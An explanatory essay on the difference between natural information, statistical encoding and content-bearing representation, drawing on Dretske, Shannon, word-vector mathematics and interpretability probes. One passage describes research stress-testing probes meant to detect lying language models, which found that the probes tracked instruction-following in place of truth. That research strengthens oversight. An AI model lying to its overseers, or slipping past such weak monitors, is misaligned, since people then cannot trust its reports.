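# Natural information, statistical encoding and content-manipulable representation in minds and machines

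## Three kinds of internal state

Cognitive scientists explain much of what people, animals and machines do by supposing that something inside them, usually called a representation, stands for something outside. On this kind of account, a rat finds the food in a maze because a state of its brain stands for the layout of the maze and steers its running. Researchers on artificial neural networks often require much less to use the word. They may write that a network represents a thing when they have found only that certain numbers inside the network vary with it. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists have long disagreed about how much more, if anything, the word should require.

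Much of the dispute comes from confusing three kinds of internal state. The first reliably correlates with something in the world. The second stores, in compressed form, regularities in the data the system learned from. The third stands for something, guides behaviour because of what it stands for, and can be wrong. Rain can illustrate all three.

### A puddle, a word vector and an umbrella

A puddle on the pavement carries natural information about rain because the two reliably go together, so one indicates the other. This doesn't require a mind or a machine. The puddle also can't be wrong about the rain. If a burst pipe filled it, the mistake is made by the passer-by who concludes that it rained. States inside a body can carry information in the same way, as a person's heart rate does about how excited the person is.

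A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable values called parameters, combines the results and passes them on. The list of numbers, or vector, that a layer produces for a given input is its activation. Engineers do not write the parameters by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the resulting activations as "opaque to a human reader".

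Language models, the networks behind chatbots, get most of their parameters from next-word training. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with "Mary had a little lamb". The model receives "Mary" and gives a probability to each word that might follow. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the parameters to make "had" more likely. Then the model receives "Mary had", and the process continues through an enormous quantity of text.

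Words enter this process as vectors of numbers called embeddings, which start out random and are adjusted during training. LMU's course notes, *Introduction to Large Language Models*, explain that in Word2Vec, an influential method from 2013, words that appear in similar contexts end up in the same region of the space. So "raccoon" lies closer to "rabbit" than to "justice", and "rain" lies near "umbrella". In Word2Vec and similar methods, each word has one fixed vector, whatever the sentence. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) describes such a vector as a compressed record of which other words a word occurs with. A language model's activations change with the surrounding text, but they too are learned from the statistics of text. States of both kinds are statistical encodings. The vector for "rain" depends on how people write about rain and does not change with the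 weather.

A commuter hears drumming on the skylight and picks up an umbrella on the way out because a state in their brain stands for rain. The same state might also lead them to shut the windows or bring in the washing. One morning the drumming comes from a neighbour hosing down the roof. The sky is clear, but the state still occurs, and the commuter walks to the station with an umbrella. The mistake is the commuter's own, and it explains why they took the umbrella.

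Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, here a pattern of neural activity, and the content is what it represents. The encyclopedia article *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) gives "it is raining here now" as an example of content. A researcher can describe a vehicle completely, down to every neuron and voltage, without saying what its content is or whether it has any.

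### Three marks of content

The terms "natural information", "statistical encoding" and "content-manipulable representation" come from *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026). Wu asks how a physical system first comes to have representations, and contrasts the third kind of state, whose origin is in question, with the first two. The distinctions are much older than this paper; Fred Dretske was already separating information from representation in the 1980s.

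On Wu's definition a content-manipulable representation has three marks:

- Target-directedness. The state stands for some feature of the environment or of the system itself, and what makes it the state it is is what it is directed at, over and above its physical properties.
- Content-sensitive downstream use. What the system does with the state depends on what the state is about, and not only on where it sits in a space of statistical or syntactic relations.
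- The possibility of error for the system itself. The state can occur when the thing it stands for is absent, and this is a failure by the system's own organisation, not just in the eyes of someone looking on.

The commuter's state has all three, but tree rings lack the last. A forester who reads a tree's age from its rings will get it wrong if severe droughts left the tree with fewer rings than years. The mistake is the forester's because, as Martínez points out, nothing in the tree reads the rings. In the usual terminology, the rings have no consumer, meaning no later part of the system that takes them in and acts on them.

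*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses a similar list of criteria, but with information, use and misrepresentation. It has information where Wu has target-directedness, and this difference matters because a state carries information about many things at once. The commuter's state correlates with rain, low air pressure and wet streets, but it is about only one of them.

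Wu's text can be read in two ways, one of which makes the notion more demanding. The introduction describes the target as states that can misrepresent and that also support structure-preserving operations such as "rule-governed inference and conceptual composition". Read straightforwardly, this makes reasoning and the combining of concepts part of the definition. Wu later denies this, calling inference and composition "symptoms" of the kind of state that the three marks define, and says a state can qualify without them. For example, a frog has neurons that respond to small dark moving spots and mediate its snapping at prey. These would not qualify on the first reading, since frogs presumably do not combine the concept of a worm with other concepts in an argument, but they could qualify on the second.

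The later reading is better. Wu relies on it to answer the objection that the standard is artificially high, and it separates what a particular state does from how clever the whole system is. Wu says explicitly that complexity does not distinguish the kinds. A fairly simple state can have content, and a very elaborate statistical encoding remains only a statistical encoding if the operations on it follow statistical position.

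The kinds are not mutually exclusive. Wu classes the hidden activations of language models as statistical encodings and leaves open whether some are also content-manipulable representations. Classing a state as a statistical encoding specifies how it came about and what regularities it compresses, but does not determine whether it also belongs to another kind.

### Information, usability and use

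Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, classify internal states differently. They come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, and acknowledge that they may not all share one concept of representation. They use "internal state" as a neutral term for any measured state of a cognitive system, and ask four questions about such a state: does it carry information about something, is that information useful (relevant to the system's goals), is it in a format that something downstream could exploit, and does the system use it?

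Information can be useful to an animal without being easy to decode, or easy to decode without being useful. The signals that leave the retina contain very useful information about which object is in view, but a simple decoder cannot extract it until the brain has processed them much further. The texture of a maze's walls might be easy to decode from a rat's brain activity even if it doesn't help the rat find the food.

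Baker and colleagues use these questions to distinguish three levels of talk about representation. At Level 1, any state that carries information counts, including heart rate. At Level 2, the state must carry information that the system could use, because the information bears on the system's goals, is in an accessible format, or both. The standard evidence at this level comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations or the firing of neurons. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state. The evidence usually comes from an intervention, in which researchers change the state and look for a change downstream. For example, manipulating a motion-sensitive area of a monkey's visual cortex changes the monkey's judgements about which way a field of dots is drifting.

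The levels are not a ranking, and a state can meet one level's criteria without meeting those of earlier levels. For example, activity in a mouse's brain that traces an imagined route through a maze may be useful later without carrying information about anything present at the time. When the group polled visitors to a conference poster in 2024, the answers were spread across the levels. Some visitors said they thought about representation at a higher level than they published at, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll was informal, but it fits a common pattern in which the evidence is a correlation and the interpretation assumes that the state is used.

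### Where the two schemes part

Wu's three kinds do not correspond one to one with the three levels, and the mismatches are instructive.

Level 1 includes far more than natural information in the puddle's sense. Any non-constant function of the data counts, so every activation in every network is a Level 1 representation of the network's input, whether or not learning shaped it. Statistical encoding has no fixed level, because it is defined by its history, while the levels depend on what a state carries and what happens to it afterwards. The vector for "rain" might be at Level 2 in one network and Level 3 in another.

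A statistical encoding can be usable without being used. Suppose that a probe can tell from an activation whether a passage is about wet weather, but no later layer uses that information. Baker and colleagues give the human example of someone who has memorised a phrase in a foreign language purely as sound. Until the person learns the language, the stored pattern does not affect how they respond to its speakers.

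Use without content is the harder case. Baker and colleagues compare a stroke that alters a frog's snapping at prey with an experimenter's stimulation of exactly the neurons that make the frog hallucinate a worm. Both are internal events that affect behaviour, but only the hallucination does so because of what it is about. An intervention therefore establishes content only if it changes behaviour in the way the supposed content would predict.

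Language models raise a subtler version of the problem. Suppose the vector for "rain" makes the word "umbrella" more probable a few words later. The network is using the vector, which is enough for Level 3. But the effect might arise entirely because the two words often occur together in text. If so, we would expect the vector to make "umbrella" somewhat more probable even in a sentence about how the rain stopped a week ago, whereas an operation that followed the content would not.

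Error does not correspond neatly to the levels either. Level 1 cannot describe it. A person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side of a cup, although the visual system carries as much information about the cup as before. Levels 2 and 3 can describe this as misrepresentation or misuse, but only relative to a task, which the researcher often chooses. If a brain area's task is to find faces, its response to a face-like electrical socket is an error. Without that assumption, the area simply responds to faces and face-like things. Wu's third mark instead requires a standard that belongs to the system.

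### When a network "represents" a city, a plan or honesty

Claims about what networks represent now reach general readers. For instance, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes patterns inside its model Claude, each linked to a word, that Claude can report and can adjust on request without writing the word. Barez and colleagues observe that studies using probes between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations, but they caution that researchers still need to consider what they can conclude from its presence.

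One example is the claim that a model represents where cities are. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes to predict the coordinates of places from the activations of the language model Llama-2, and the probes accounted for 88 to 91 per cent of the variation. Barenholtz ran the same kind of test on fixed word vectors, with no language model involved, and got 50 to 59 per cent. Places in one region share a vocabulary of language, culture and weather, so a record of which words appear near each other already contains a rough geography. Barenholtz finds that the language model's advantage lies mostly in putting places in the right country. Successful decoding thus establishes a good statistical encoding, but it doesn't settle whether the model has anything like a map that it uses as a map.

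For a plan, the question is whether the model uses what a probe can decode. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets whose first line ended in a word such as "fright". In the largest model of each of three families, a probe at the line break could often predict the coming rhyme word before the model began the second line. The researchers then replaced the activation at that point with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the output to the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of cases in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models kept relying on the word at the end of the first line.

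The other models may still prepare a rhyme elsewhere. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that interfering with the internal features tied to the rhyme also changed the words leading up to it. This change was larger than random sampling produces in models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in much smaller models.

A loose use of "represents" could do the most harm in work on honesty, because developers hope to catch lying models by probing their activations. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes for truth, lies and deception. In one test, the model was given a sum and told to answer in square brackets. The true answer came in the wrong kind of brackets and the false answer in square brackets, so only the false answer followed the instruction. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of three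 tests of this kind. Many tracked whether an answer followed instructions, or how likely the model was to give it, both of which tend to correlate with truth in ordinary training data. The group also trained a new probe, partly on answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three tests.

How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. A monitor needs only information that still tracks truth in new situations, so it can work even if the model doesn't use the state that the probe reads. Altering that state can make the model more honest only if the model uses it. Saying that the model lied, in the ordinary sense of stating what it believes to be false, implies that it has a state whose content contradicts what it said.

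## The view that carrying information is enough

The most permissive view is that a state represents anything it carries information about. Baker and colleagues call this Level 1, and it requires neither a consumer nor any possibility of error. Its main attraction is that researchers can measure information without first deciding what a mind is. They repeatedly record a state alongside some feature of the world and estimate how much one depends on the other.

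*The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) measured representation in simulated agents as the information that their internal states shared with the environment, given the states of their sensors. Holding the sensors fixed excludes information that a state merely passes on from the current input. The measure rose over the generations, and it rose more easily in one type of network than in another. That comparison would be hard to make with a richer notion of representation.

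The view also suits machine learning. Engineers call the activity of any hidden layer a representation of the input, and study what makes some representations better than others. One proposal, the information bottleneck principle, is that the best representations keep everything in the input that is relevant to the task and discard the rest. As Baker and colleagues point out, a layer that falls short of this ideal is still a representation on the permissive view, so researchers can continue this work without first agreeing on what counts as a representation.

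Much of neuroscience works similarly. *A new perspective on representational problems* (Eliasmith, 2005) describes recordings from H1, a motion-sensitive neuron about four synapses behind a blowfly's photoreceptors. The experimenters estimated how often each firing rate occurred with each velocity of the scene. From the same data they could work out how the neuron responds to a known velocity, which gave an S-shaped curve, or what velocity a known firing rate indicates, which gave a nearly straight line. Eliasmith thinks neuroscientists have neglected the second calculation, although it is closer to the fly's own problem of working out velocity from the firing alone.

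In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) complains that cognitive scientists often treat information as something minds impose on meaningless events. A theory of mind that starts from this idea assumes the ability to interpret, which it was meant to explain. If information existed before minds did, it can help explain how minds arose.

### Dretske's definition and Shannon's measure

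The book that Dretske was summarising, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), has the classic definition of what information a particular signal carries. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given its reading, the probability of petrol is 1. So no signal can carry the information that s is F when s is not F, and Dretske thinks "false information" is not a kind of information.

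Dretske requires a signal to make a fact certain because a lower threshold, such as a probability of 0.9, would cause problems. A signal could give each of two independent facts a probability of 0.91, and so carry the information that each holds but not that both do, because the probability of both is only about 0.83. Information could also be lost in copying. If C makes B 91 per cent probable and B makes A 91 per cent probable, each step meets the threshold, but C may leave A below it. Finally, Dretske wants information to be enough for knowledge, and someone who draws a ball blind from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, even though the probability that it is red is above 0.9.

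Claude Shannon's theory of communication, from 1948, measures something else. The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about it, and the mutual information between X and Y is the average amount by which learning Y reduces that uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. (Wu's preprint misprints the first formula, with "sup" in place of the summation sign.)

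An example shows how much the two notions differ. Suppose a fire burns on 100 days out of 1,000, and smoke appears on 90 per cent of the days with a fire and 10 per cent of the days without one. Smoke then appears on 90 days with a fire and 90 without, so the probability of fire given smoke is 0.5. The probability of fire given no smoke is 10 in 820, or about 0.01.

Before anyone looks for smoke, the uncertainty about fire is 0.47 bits. It is 1 bit on smoky days, when the odds are even, and about 0.1 bits on other days. The average, weighted by how common each kind of day is, is 0.26 bits. The mutual information is the initial uncertainty minus this average, or about 0.21 bits. So smoke carries Shannon information about fire, but it does not carry Dretske's information that there is a fire, because that requires the probability of fire given smoke to be 1, and here it is 0.5.

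The example also shows why Dretske thought an average could not supply content. Seeing smoke makes an observer less certain whether there is a fire, because a fire was unlikely before and is now as likely as not. The overall reduction in uncertainty comes from the days without smoke. The 0.21 bits is an average over days with and without smoke, so it does not specify what smoke on a particular day indicates.

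### Information without certainty

Critics soon objected that hardly anything meets Dretske's standard. In *Probability and information*, Suppes thought that requiring a probability of 1 was a mistake, but that the general plan could survive it. Eliasmith notes that the probabilities experimenters measure in neurons are never 1, so on Dretske's definition no recorded response carries any information about a stimulus.

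Dretske replies that every judgement about information treats some background facts, which he calls channel conditions, as fixed. An engineer who calls a voltmeter reliable, for example, ignores the possibility that its spring will suddenly behave like putty. This reply handles far-fetched cases but not ordinary ones. In *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, Scarantino gives the example of children who ring a doorbell and run away. This happens often enough that a ring does not guarantee a visitor is at the door, yet people still learn something from it.

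Scarantino proposes instead that a signal carries information about a state of affairs when it changes the probability of that state, relative to a set of background data. The size of the change is log₂ of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. When smoke raises the probability of fire from 0.1 to 0.5, the change is log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 2.3 bits in favour of fire. Scarantino calls this change incremental support and the resulting probability overall support. Smoke gives fire strong incremental support but only middling overall support. Dretske's definition required both an increase in probability and a final probability of 1.

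Other probabilistic theories differ over which correlations count. Nicholas Shea's 2007 version also requires the signal to raise the probability, but adds that it must do so for a common natural reason within some region of space and time. In her earlier work, Ruth Millikan also excluded accidental correlations, and required a correlation strong enough to have influenced how organisms use the sign. Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, observes that this requirement makes information depend on a user with the right history, whereas Dretske treated information as a commodity that existed before minds.

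Scarantino counts accidental correlations as carrying information. If every coin in someone's pocket happens to be silver, the fact that a coin came from that pocket carries information about its metal, provided the background data include the fact that all the coins there are silver. The correlation is unreliable, since a copper coin put in the pocket would still be copper, but Scarantino treats reliability as a separate matter.

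All these theories raise the question of which cases to count. Millikan's example is a bacterium that steers by the earth's magnetic field. Magnetic north is the direction of water with less oxygen in the northern hemisphere, but not in the southern. How well the bacterium's internal magnet indicates low-oxygen water therefore depends on whether one counts only northern waters or the whole ocean. Scarantino accepts this and makes information relative to background data, but holds that the amount is objective once the data are fixed.

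The amount of information a signal carries depends partly on how often the thing it signals occurs. If fires burned on half of all days, equally reliable smoke would carry 0.53 bits about fire instead of 0.21. An experimenter who shows faces on half the trials can expect a similar effect, so the number of bits measured in a laboratory depends partly on the choice of stimuli.

### Isaac's vector of probability changes

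Most philosophers have taken Shannon's theory to measure the amount of information but not its content. Shannon called meaning irrelevant to the engineering problem. Piccinini and Scarantino point out in *Computation vs. Information Processing* that a nonsense string can carry more Shannon information than the word "avocado" if it is less expected.

Isaac (2018) disagrees, arguing in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information* that the theory already contains a notion of content, which people miss because they look only at the averages. For him, the content of an event is the full list of changes it makes to the probabilities of other events, each expressed as the same log ratio that Scarantino uses. In the example, the list for smoke has about +2.3 for fire and −0.85 for no fire. A fuller list would have high values for danger and poor visibility, and a negative one for a thunderstorm.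 Events with similar lists are close in meaning, such as dark clouds and low pressure, which both indicate rain. Isaac traces the idea to Alan Turing, who measured information in his wartime codebreaking to find out what a message meant.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms made an earlier version of this proposal. Scarantino's reservation is that Skyrms's list omits the final probabilities, which are what a receiver mostly wants to know. Scarantino would report both the changes in probability and the final values. This seems right, because a fivefold rise in the probability of fire calls for different action depending on whether it ends at 0.5 or 0.0005.

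Isaac also offers evidence from language. John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy built vectors for words from counts of the words around them, and tested the vectors on tasks such as choosing a synonym. The best vectors were lists of these log ratios with every negative value replaced by zero. The unmodified lists, which match Isaac's definition exactly, did worst of the kinds tested. Isaac blames the limited amount of text, since a word pair may be missing only because the sample was small. That explanation is reasonable, but the experiment still supports an amended definition rather than the original. Isaac adds that such vectors capture what words indicate about other words, not what they mean about the world.

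### Too many contents

Representation has a direction. For example, a map represents a city, but the city does not represent the map. Mutual information, however, is symmetric, since I(X;Y) always equals I(Y;X). Baker and colleagues note that on the permissive view, causes represent their effects as much as effects represent their causes.

Isaac replies that on his theory an event means a change in probabilities, and that change is not itself an event that could mean something in return. This restores a direction, but only in a formal sense. Fire has a list too, and its entry for smoke is log₂(0.9/0.18), the same 2.3 bits, so fire means smoke exactly as much as smoke means fire. Isaac accepts this. Someone who sees flames through the window of a fire door may well take them as a sign of smoke and cover their face. He says that which events serve as signs depends on what an organism can perceive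 and what matters to it. The direction therefore comes from the organism, not from the correlation alone.

A second difficulty is that a single state carries information about many things. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. According to Baker and colleagues, such a cell plausibly represents, at Level 1, an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a piece of texture all at once. Dretske regarded this as a feature of information, since a signal that something is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. But it is awkward for a theory of representation, because explanations of behaviour usually need a state to represent something more specific.

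One remedy is to pick the strongest correlation. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Information and Metacognition*, examine a rule of this kind from the psychologist Marius Usher. On Usher's rule, a state R represents S when S makes R more probable than any other candidate does, and R makes S more probable than any other representational state does. Neuroscientists do something similar when they take a cell to represent the stimulus most likely to activate it.

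Sebastián and Artiga doubt that the rule can establish that a brain state represents something in the world. When a person watches a red object move, the brain first processes colour and motion separately and then combines them. The combined state depends on the object only through the earlier states, so it will usually correlate with the earlier motion state at least as well as with the object. The rule therefore gives no reason to say that the combined state represents the object rather than the motion state. Psychologists need to distinguish the two, because some mental states are about other mental states, as when people notice that they are afraid.

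### No room for error

The best-known objection is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor pressed in the 1980s. The commuter's state correlates best with "rain or hosing". If that disjunction is its content, the state was right on the morning of the hose, even though we would like to say that it represented rain and was wrong. Any apparent error can be removed in this way by adding its cause to the content.

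Dretske appealed to learning to solve this problem. A child who is taught the concept of a bird develops an internal structure that responds to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the structure has occurred without the information it was developed to carry, and the child has a false belief. Fodor objected that an aeroplane shown during the lessons would have had the same effect, so the structure was responding to birds or aeroplanes from the start. Whether or not Fodor is right, Dretske's solution goes beyond the permissive view because it makes content depend on the role a structure has acquired. He developed this idea into a theory of function in 1988.

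Probabilistic theories allow a signal to carry information about something that is not so. An eagle alarm call raises the probability of an eagle even when no eagle is present. On Isaac's and Scarantino's accounts, the call is still not mistaken, because the probability really has gone up.

Usher's rule allows for mistakes, since a state can occur without the thing it correlates with best. But it can count the wrong cases as mistakes. Suppose rain is often too soft to hear, while the hose is always loud. Then hosing makes the commuter's state more probable than rain does. The rule therefore gives the state the content "hosing", even if it rains a hundred days a year and the neighbour hoses the roof only once, so the commuter counts as wrong whenever rain causes the state.

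Level 1 cannot describe the mistake of the person in prism glasses, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the cup is on the left or the right equally often, and the person's visual system goes into state A when the cup is on the left and state B when the cup is on the right. The state carries 1 bit of information about the cup's position. With the glasses on, A occurs when the cup is on the right and B when it is on the left. The person now reaches to the wrong side every time, but the state still carries 1 bit, because swapping the two values throughout does not change the mutual information.

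Isaac offers a partial reply. Shannon's theory assumes that probabilities are stable, and Isaac suggests that error might arise when they change. If the correlations that held before the person put on the glasses fix the content of A, then A still means "left" and is now wrong. But the reply must also explain why the old correlations fix the content. The obvious candidate is that the person's reaching was tuned to them. People who wear such glasses for long enough learn to reach correctly again. The amount of information stays the same throughout, but the rest of the system learns to use the state differently.

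### Why processing cannot add information

A theorem called the data processing inequality creates a further difficulty. If X affects Z only by way of Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

No operation on Y, however clever, can produce more information about X than Y already had. The last layer of an image classifier cannot carry more information about which animal is in a photograph than the pixels do, and the visual cortex cannot get more from a glance than the retina supplied. If representing something were just a matter of carrying information about it, the raw input would be at least as good a representation as anything the later layers produce. A layer that shuffled the pixels by a fixed scheme would be just as good too. (The inequality also strengthens Sebastián and Artiga's objection, because a state late in a chain shares at least as much information with the whole of the stage before it as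 with the world.)

Dretske answers that recognition consists in losing information. Someone who glances round a room may see 28 people without coming to believe that there are 28, because that detail is in the visual experience but isn't passed on to belief. Recognising an apple as an apple means keeping the information that it is an apple and dropping its size, its colour and the bowl it is in. A program that reads handwriting must likewise ignore the slant and size of a letter A to recognise it as an A.

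This is a good description of what later layers do, and the information bottleneck principle makes it precise. But a layer that kept only the brightness of one corner pixel would also lose nearly all the information in the image. A layer has to lose the right information, which depends on the task.

Another answer is to count only the information that a simple decoder can extract, which is the idea behind probes. Baker and colleagues compare the retina's signals to an encrypted file, which could be said to represent its contents only for those who have the key. Both answers give up the claim that carrying information is enough, since the first also requires a task and the second requires a decoder.

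### What covariation explains

Covariation still explains a good deal, including why some ways of behaving work. In the earlier example, a warden who investigates on every smoky day and no others goes out on 18 per cent of days and finds 90 per cent of the fires. If smoke were equally common with and without a fire, it would carry no information about fires, and no way of using it would find more of them than going out on the same number of days chosen at random.

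It also helps to explain learning. Scarantino cites the psychologist Robert Rescorla's finding that an animal learns to expect a shock when it hears a bell only if the bell changes the probability of a shock. If a shock is 20 per cent likely whether or not the bell rings, the bell is useless as a warning, however often the two occur together.

Piccinini and Scarantino give the example of a car's computer, which regulates fuel injection and ignition timing by processing strings of digits. It could carry out the same operations on digits that had nothing to do with the car, so the computation alone does not explain why the engine runs well. The explanation must also include the fact that the digits carry information about the state of the car.

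## The view that networks hold only statistical encodings

Many people accept that the states of a neural network carry information but deny that any of them stand for things in the world. On their view, training produces only statistical encodings. Their best argument is that the statistics of text alone explain much of what networks do. Researchers can now give most of that explanation mathematically for word vectors.

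### From word counts to word vectors

The explanation starts from the distributional hypothesis, according to which words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. For example, "doctor" and "nurse" both appear near "hospital" and "patient", so a program can group them without a definition of either. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) traces the hypothesis to the linguist Zellig Harris in 1954.

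To use this idea, an engineer needs a measure of how strongly two words go together. Raw counts are a poor one, because "the" occurs near everything. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often a word w and a context word c occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))]

PMI is zero when the two words occur together as often as expected by chance, positive when they occur together more often, and negative when they do so less often. It is the same log ratio that Scarantino and Isaac use for signals, and its average over all pairs is the mutual information.

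Word2Vec's best-known training method learns word vectors without explicitly calculating PMI. It pairs each word in a text with the words within a few places on either side. For every real pair, it makes k fake pairs by combining the word with others drawn at random. Each word has one vector for when it is the central word and another for when it is part of the context. Training adjusts the vectors so that the product w · c of a pair's central vector w and context vector c (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) is high for real pairs and low for fake ones.

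Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), worked out which value of the product is best for a given pair. A higher value improves the program's score whenever the pair really occurs and worsens it whenever the pair comes up as a fake. The two effects balance when

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k.

So if the vectors have enough dimensions, the best ones are those whose products reproduce the whole table of PMI values, shifted by a constant. The method therefore implicitly factorises the shifted table, which means it finds two smaller tables whose product is the large one.

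In practice the vectors have too few dimensions to reproduce the full table exactly. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary, from English Wikipedia, had 189,533 words, so the table would have about 36 billion entries. With 500 dimensions, the two sets of vectors contain about 190 million numbers, and the training method prioritises accuracy on frequent pairs. Levy and Goldberg also factorised a PMI table directly by standard linear algebra, without training. The resulting vectors could match Word2Vec's when used to judge how similar two words are, but Word2Vec's were still better for analogies.

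### Rain, sun and one number per word

A very small case shows what such a factorisation keeps. Suppose that in some collection of text "rain" occurs 8 times with "umbrella" and 2 times with "beach", while "sun" occurs 2 times with "umbrella" and 8 times with "beach". "Rain" with "umbrella" makes up 8 of the 20 pairs, or 0.4. Each word appears in half of the pairs, so chance would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The PMI is therefore log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.68. For "rain" with "beach" it is log₂(0.1/0.25), or about −1.32. The full table is:

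| | umbrella | beach |
|---|---|---|
| rain | 0.68 | −1.32 |
| sun | −1.32 | 0.68 |

This table is the sum of two simpler ones:

[[0.68, −1.32], [−1.32, 0.68]] = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] + [[−0.32, −0.32], [−0.32, −0.32]]

The table of ones and minus ones is the largest component, with a size (singular value) of exactly 2. The other component has a size of about 0.64 and the same value in every cell, so it doesn't help distinguish the words. An encoding with one number per word keeps the larger component and drops the other. It assigns +1 to "rain" and "umbrella" and −1 to "sun" and "beach". Multiplying these numbers gives back the table of ones and minus ones, so one number per word is enough to keep the main contrast in the text.

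Suppose someone swaps every "rain" and "sun" in the text. Training produces the same two points, at +1 and −1, but with their names swapped. Anyone who sees only the points and the distances between them cannot detect the swap. The word counts also don't show why "sun" now goes with "umbrella". The writers might use the word "sun" for rain, or they might live in a place where people carry umbrellas against the sun. The vector for "sun" has the same position in both cases, so its position alone does not determine what it is about.

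A larger vocabulary does not remove the difficulty. The four-word pattern is perfectly symmetrical, whereas "rain" probably has a unique place among 189,533 words. But that place still consists of relations to other vectors, and swapping two words throughout the text would leave the arrangement unchanged. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a related point with their story of an octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on an undersea cable.

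### Analogies, circles and trees

Word vectors have other properties that can look like understanding. The most famous is that the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". Nobody trains the vectors to do this. Until recently it was unclear why it happens, and a critic of the encoding view could suggest that the vectors had captured something about royalty and gender beyond word counts.

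*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) simplifies Word2Vec's training objective enough to solve it exactly. It replaces PMI with a similar measure, which takes the difference between a pair's actual and chance probabilities and divides it by their average. A pair that never occurs then scores −2 instead of minus infinity. The paper proves that when the vectors start very small, training learns the components of the table of scores one at a time, largest first, until all the vectors' dimensions are used. On two billion tokens of Wikipedia text, the largest components corresponded to recognisable topics, and the vectors closely resembled Word2Vec's. The analysis also confirms that only the relations between vectors matter, since rotating all the vectors together doesn't change their products.

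The analogies follow from a further assumption, which Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, took from psychological work on word meaning. They treat each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and assume that each attribute affects the neighbouring words independently of the others. Independent effects on a probability multiply, so their logarithms add, and the PMI of two words becomes a sum with one contribution from each attribute. Changing one attribute moves a word's vector by the same step whatever its other attributes are, so the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen", and the analogy holds exactly in the model.

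It holds approximately in real text. The model implies that analogies should work better with vectors built from the logarithm of the ratio than from the ratio itself, and the group found this when they tested it on Wikipedia text. The model also explains an odd earlier finding, that the analogies still work when researchers delete from the text every pairing of a masculine word with its feminine counterpart. The contrast between "king" and "queen" affects how both words occur with the rest of the vocabulary, so removing a few pairings has little effect on it.

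*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the curved representations of continuous subjects, such as time and place, to patterns in how often words occur together. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so April occurs with May about as often as September occurs with October. The components of a co-occurrence table with this symmetry are waves that run round the year. The two largest are the sine and cosine of a single yearly cycle, and plotting each month by its values on these two puts the twelve months in a circle. Years of history do not wrap round, so they form an open curve, and places form a curved sheet from which a probe can recover latitude and longitude. The group found the same shapes in Word2Vec-style vectors and inside language models.

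Hierarchical categories produce tree-like arrangements of word vectors. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses WordNet, a database that arranges words by kind, so that "dog" falls under "animal". The further apart two words are in this hierarchy, the less they tend to occur together. If co-occurrence depends only on this distance, the geometry of the vectors follows from the theory, and adding dimensions preserves finer distinctions between kinds.

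The shape of a set of vectors is therefore poor evidence against the encoding view. For example, a table of word counts is enough to produce vectors for the months that lie in a circle, in calendar order.

### What context adds

Schüle explains that a language model has a different activation for "play" in "the children play" than in "theatrical play". The usual kind of language model, the transformer, does this through a mechanism called attention, which lets the activation for each word depend on those for other words in the passage.

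Counting word sequences is not enough on its own to predict the next word. Schüle cites an estimate that a table of probabilities for every ten-word sequence from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need up to 10⁵⁰ entries. Older models therefore used only the last few words. A neural network instead learns a function from contexts to probabilities, and because related words have similar vectors, what it learns from one sentence affects its predictions for many others. A model trained on many sentences about kittens asleep on sofas will give a reasonable probability to a sentence about a puppy asleep on a couch, even if that sentence never appeared in its training data.

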